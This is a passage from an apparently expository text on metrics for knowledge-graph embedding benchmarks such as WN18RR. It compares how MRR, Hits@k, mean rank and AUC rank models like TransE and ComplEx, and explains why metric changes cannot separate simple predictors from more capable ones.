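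The score also needs a comparison with popularity ranking, which orders candidates by how often they are the answer. If "male" and "female" are the only candidates for a gender relation and 78% of the answers are "male", a predictor that always ranks "male" first has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.89.

### Disagreement between metrics

Gul and Bhat collected published results for 20 models on five benchmarks and ranked the models by each metric. Mean rank is the average position of the correct answer. DualE is a geometric model, like TransE and RotatE.

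| Model | Place by mean rank | by MRR | by Hits@1 | by Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualE | 1 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| TransE | 3 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| RotatE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| ComplEx | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| HolE | 17 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

TransE's results on WN18RR suggest one reason for the disagreement. It ranked the correct answer in the top ten 49.5% of the time, about as often as DistMult, but ranked it first only 2.8% of the time, versus 39.7% for DistMult. This fits TransE's trouble with symmetric relations, where it tends to rank the entity in the question first. Comparing the two metrics reveals a fault in how the model represents relations that we would miss by looking at either one alone.

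To get a single ranking, Gul and Bhat compared seven formulas for combining the metrics. They preferred an average of z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the mean on each metric. This average ranks DualE first and ComplEx third. They tested the formulas for properties such as stability between datasets and agreement with the original metrics, but none of those tests checks whether the winning model has learned more about relations. The published scores also come from models that different groups trained, and training settings alone can change a model's rank.

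In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) found a similar conflict with models trained under controlled conditions. Li compared MRR with AUC, the share of wrong candidates that score below the correct answer. Among five embedding models and a popularity baseline on WN18RR, the two metrics gave different orders for 6 of the 15 pairs. TransE had the highest AUC, 0.970, and the lowest MRR of the trained models, 0.238.

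Li also tested how the list of candidate answers affects the scores. WN18RR contains only 41,105 of the 112,199 word senses that its relations join in WordNet. Li trained the models on the larger graph and ranked the answers to the same test questions with and without the missing word senses as candidates. For about half of the questions, at least one added candidate scored above the correct answer, but the embedding models' MRR fell by only 0.006 to 0.013. One pair of models changed places in AUC. DistMult led ConvE by 0.006 without the added candidates and trailed it by 0.010 with them. This reversal remained when Li kept only candidates of the right part of speech, but disappeared when Li weighted the added word senses to match the degrees of the original ones. DistMult stayed ahead in MRR throughout.

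### What a new metric leaves unchanged

On WN18, the stricter pair ranking shows that DistMult cannot represent the direction of a relation, and ComplEx's score of 0.904 is good evidence that it has learned the directions of the relations. But RuleN scores 0.968 on the same test, and a simple lookup can answer most of WN18's questions by reversing a known triple. A model could get a perfect score on the pair ranking without combining two facts.

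The other corrections have the same limit. Giving rare answers extra weight removes the advantage of counting, but a rare word sense in WN18RR is still easy to find if the training set contains the fact in reverse. A model ranking a type-restricted list can still use popularity and distance as clues. Changing the task may not help either. Gul and Bhat cite a study that built a dataset, YAGO3-TC, for judging directly whether triples are true. The study found that simple type-based methods could do as well as more complex embedding models.

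Every ranking metric is computed from the order in which a model places the candidates. If a local predictor produces the same order as a more capable model, the two get the same score on all of these metrics, however the questions are weighted. Telling them apart requires questions they answer differently, or a change to the facts that one of them depends on. Khalid and Schockaert asked about family chains longer than any in training, and Betz and colleagues added false hypernyms to WN18RR. Both could use ordinary measures (accuracy and MRR, respectively) because they had changed the test.
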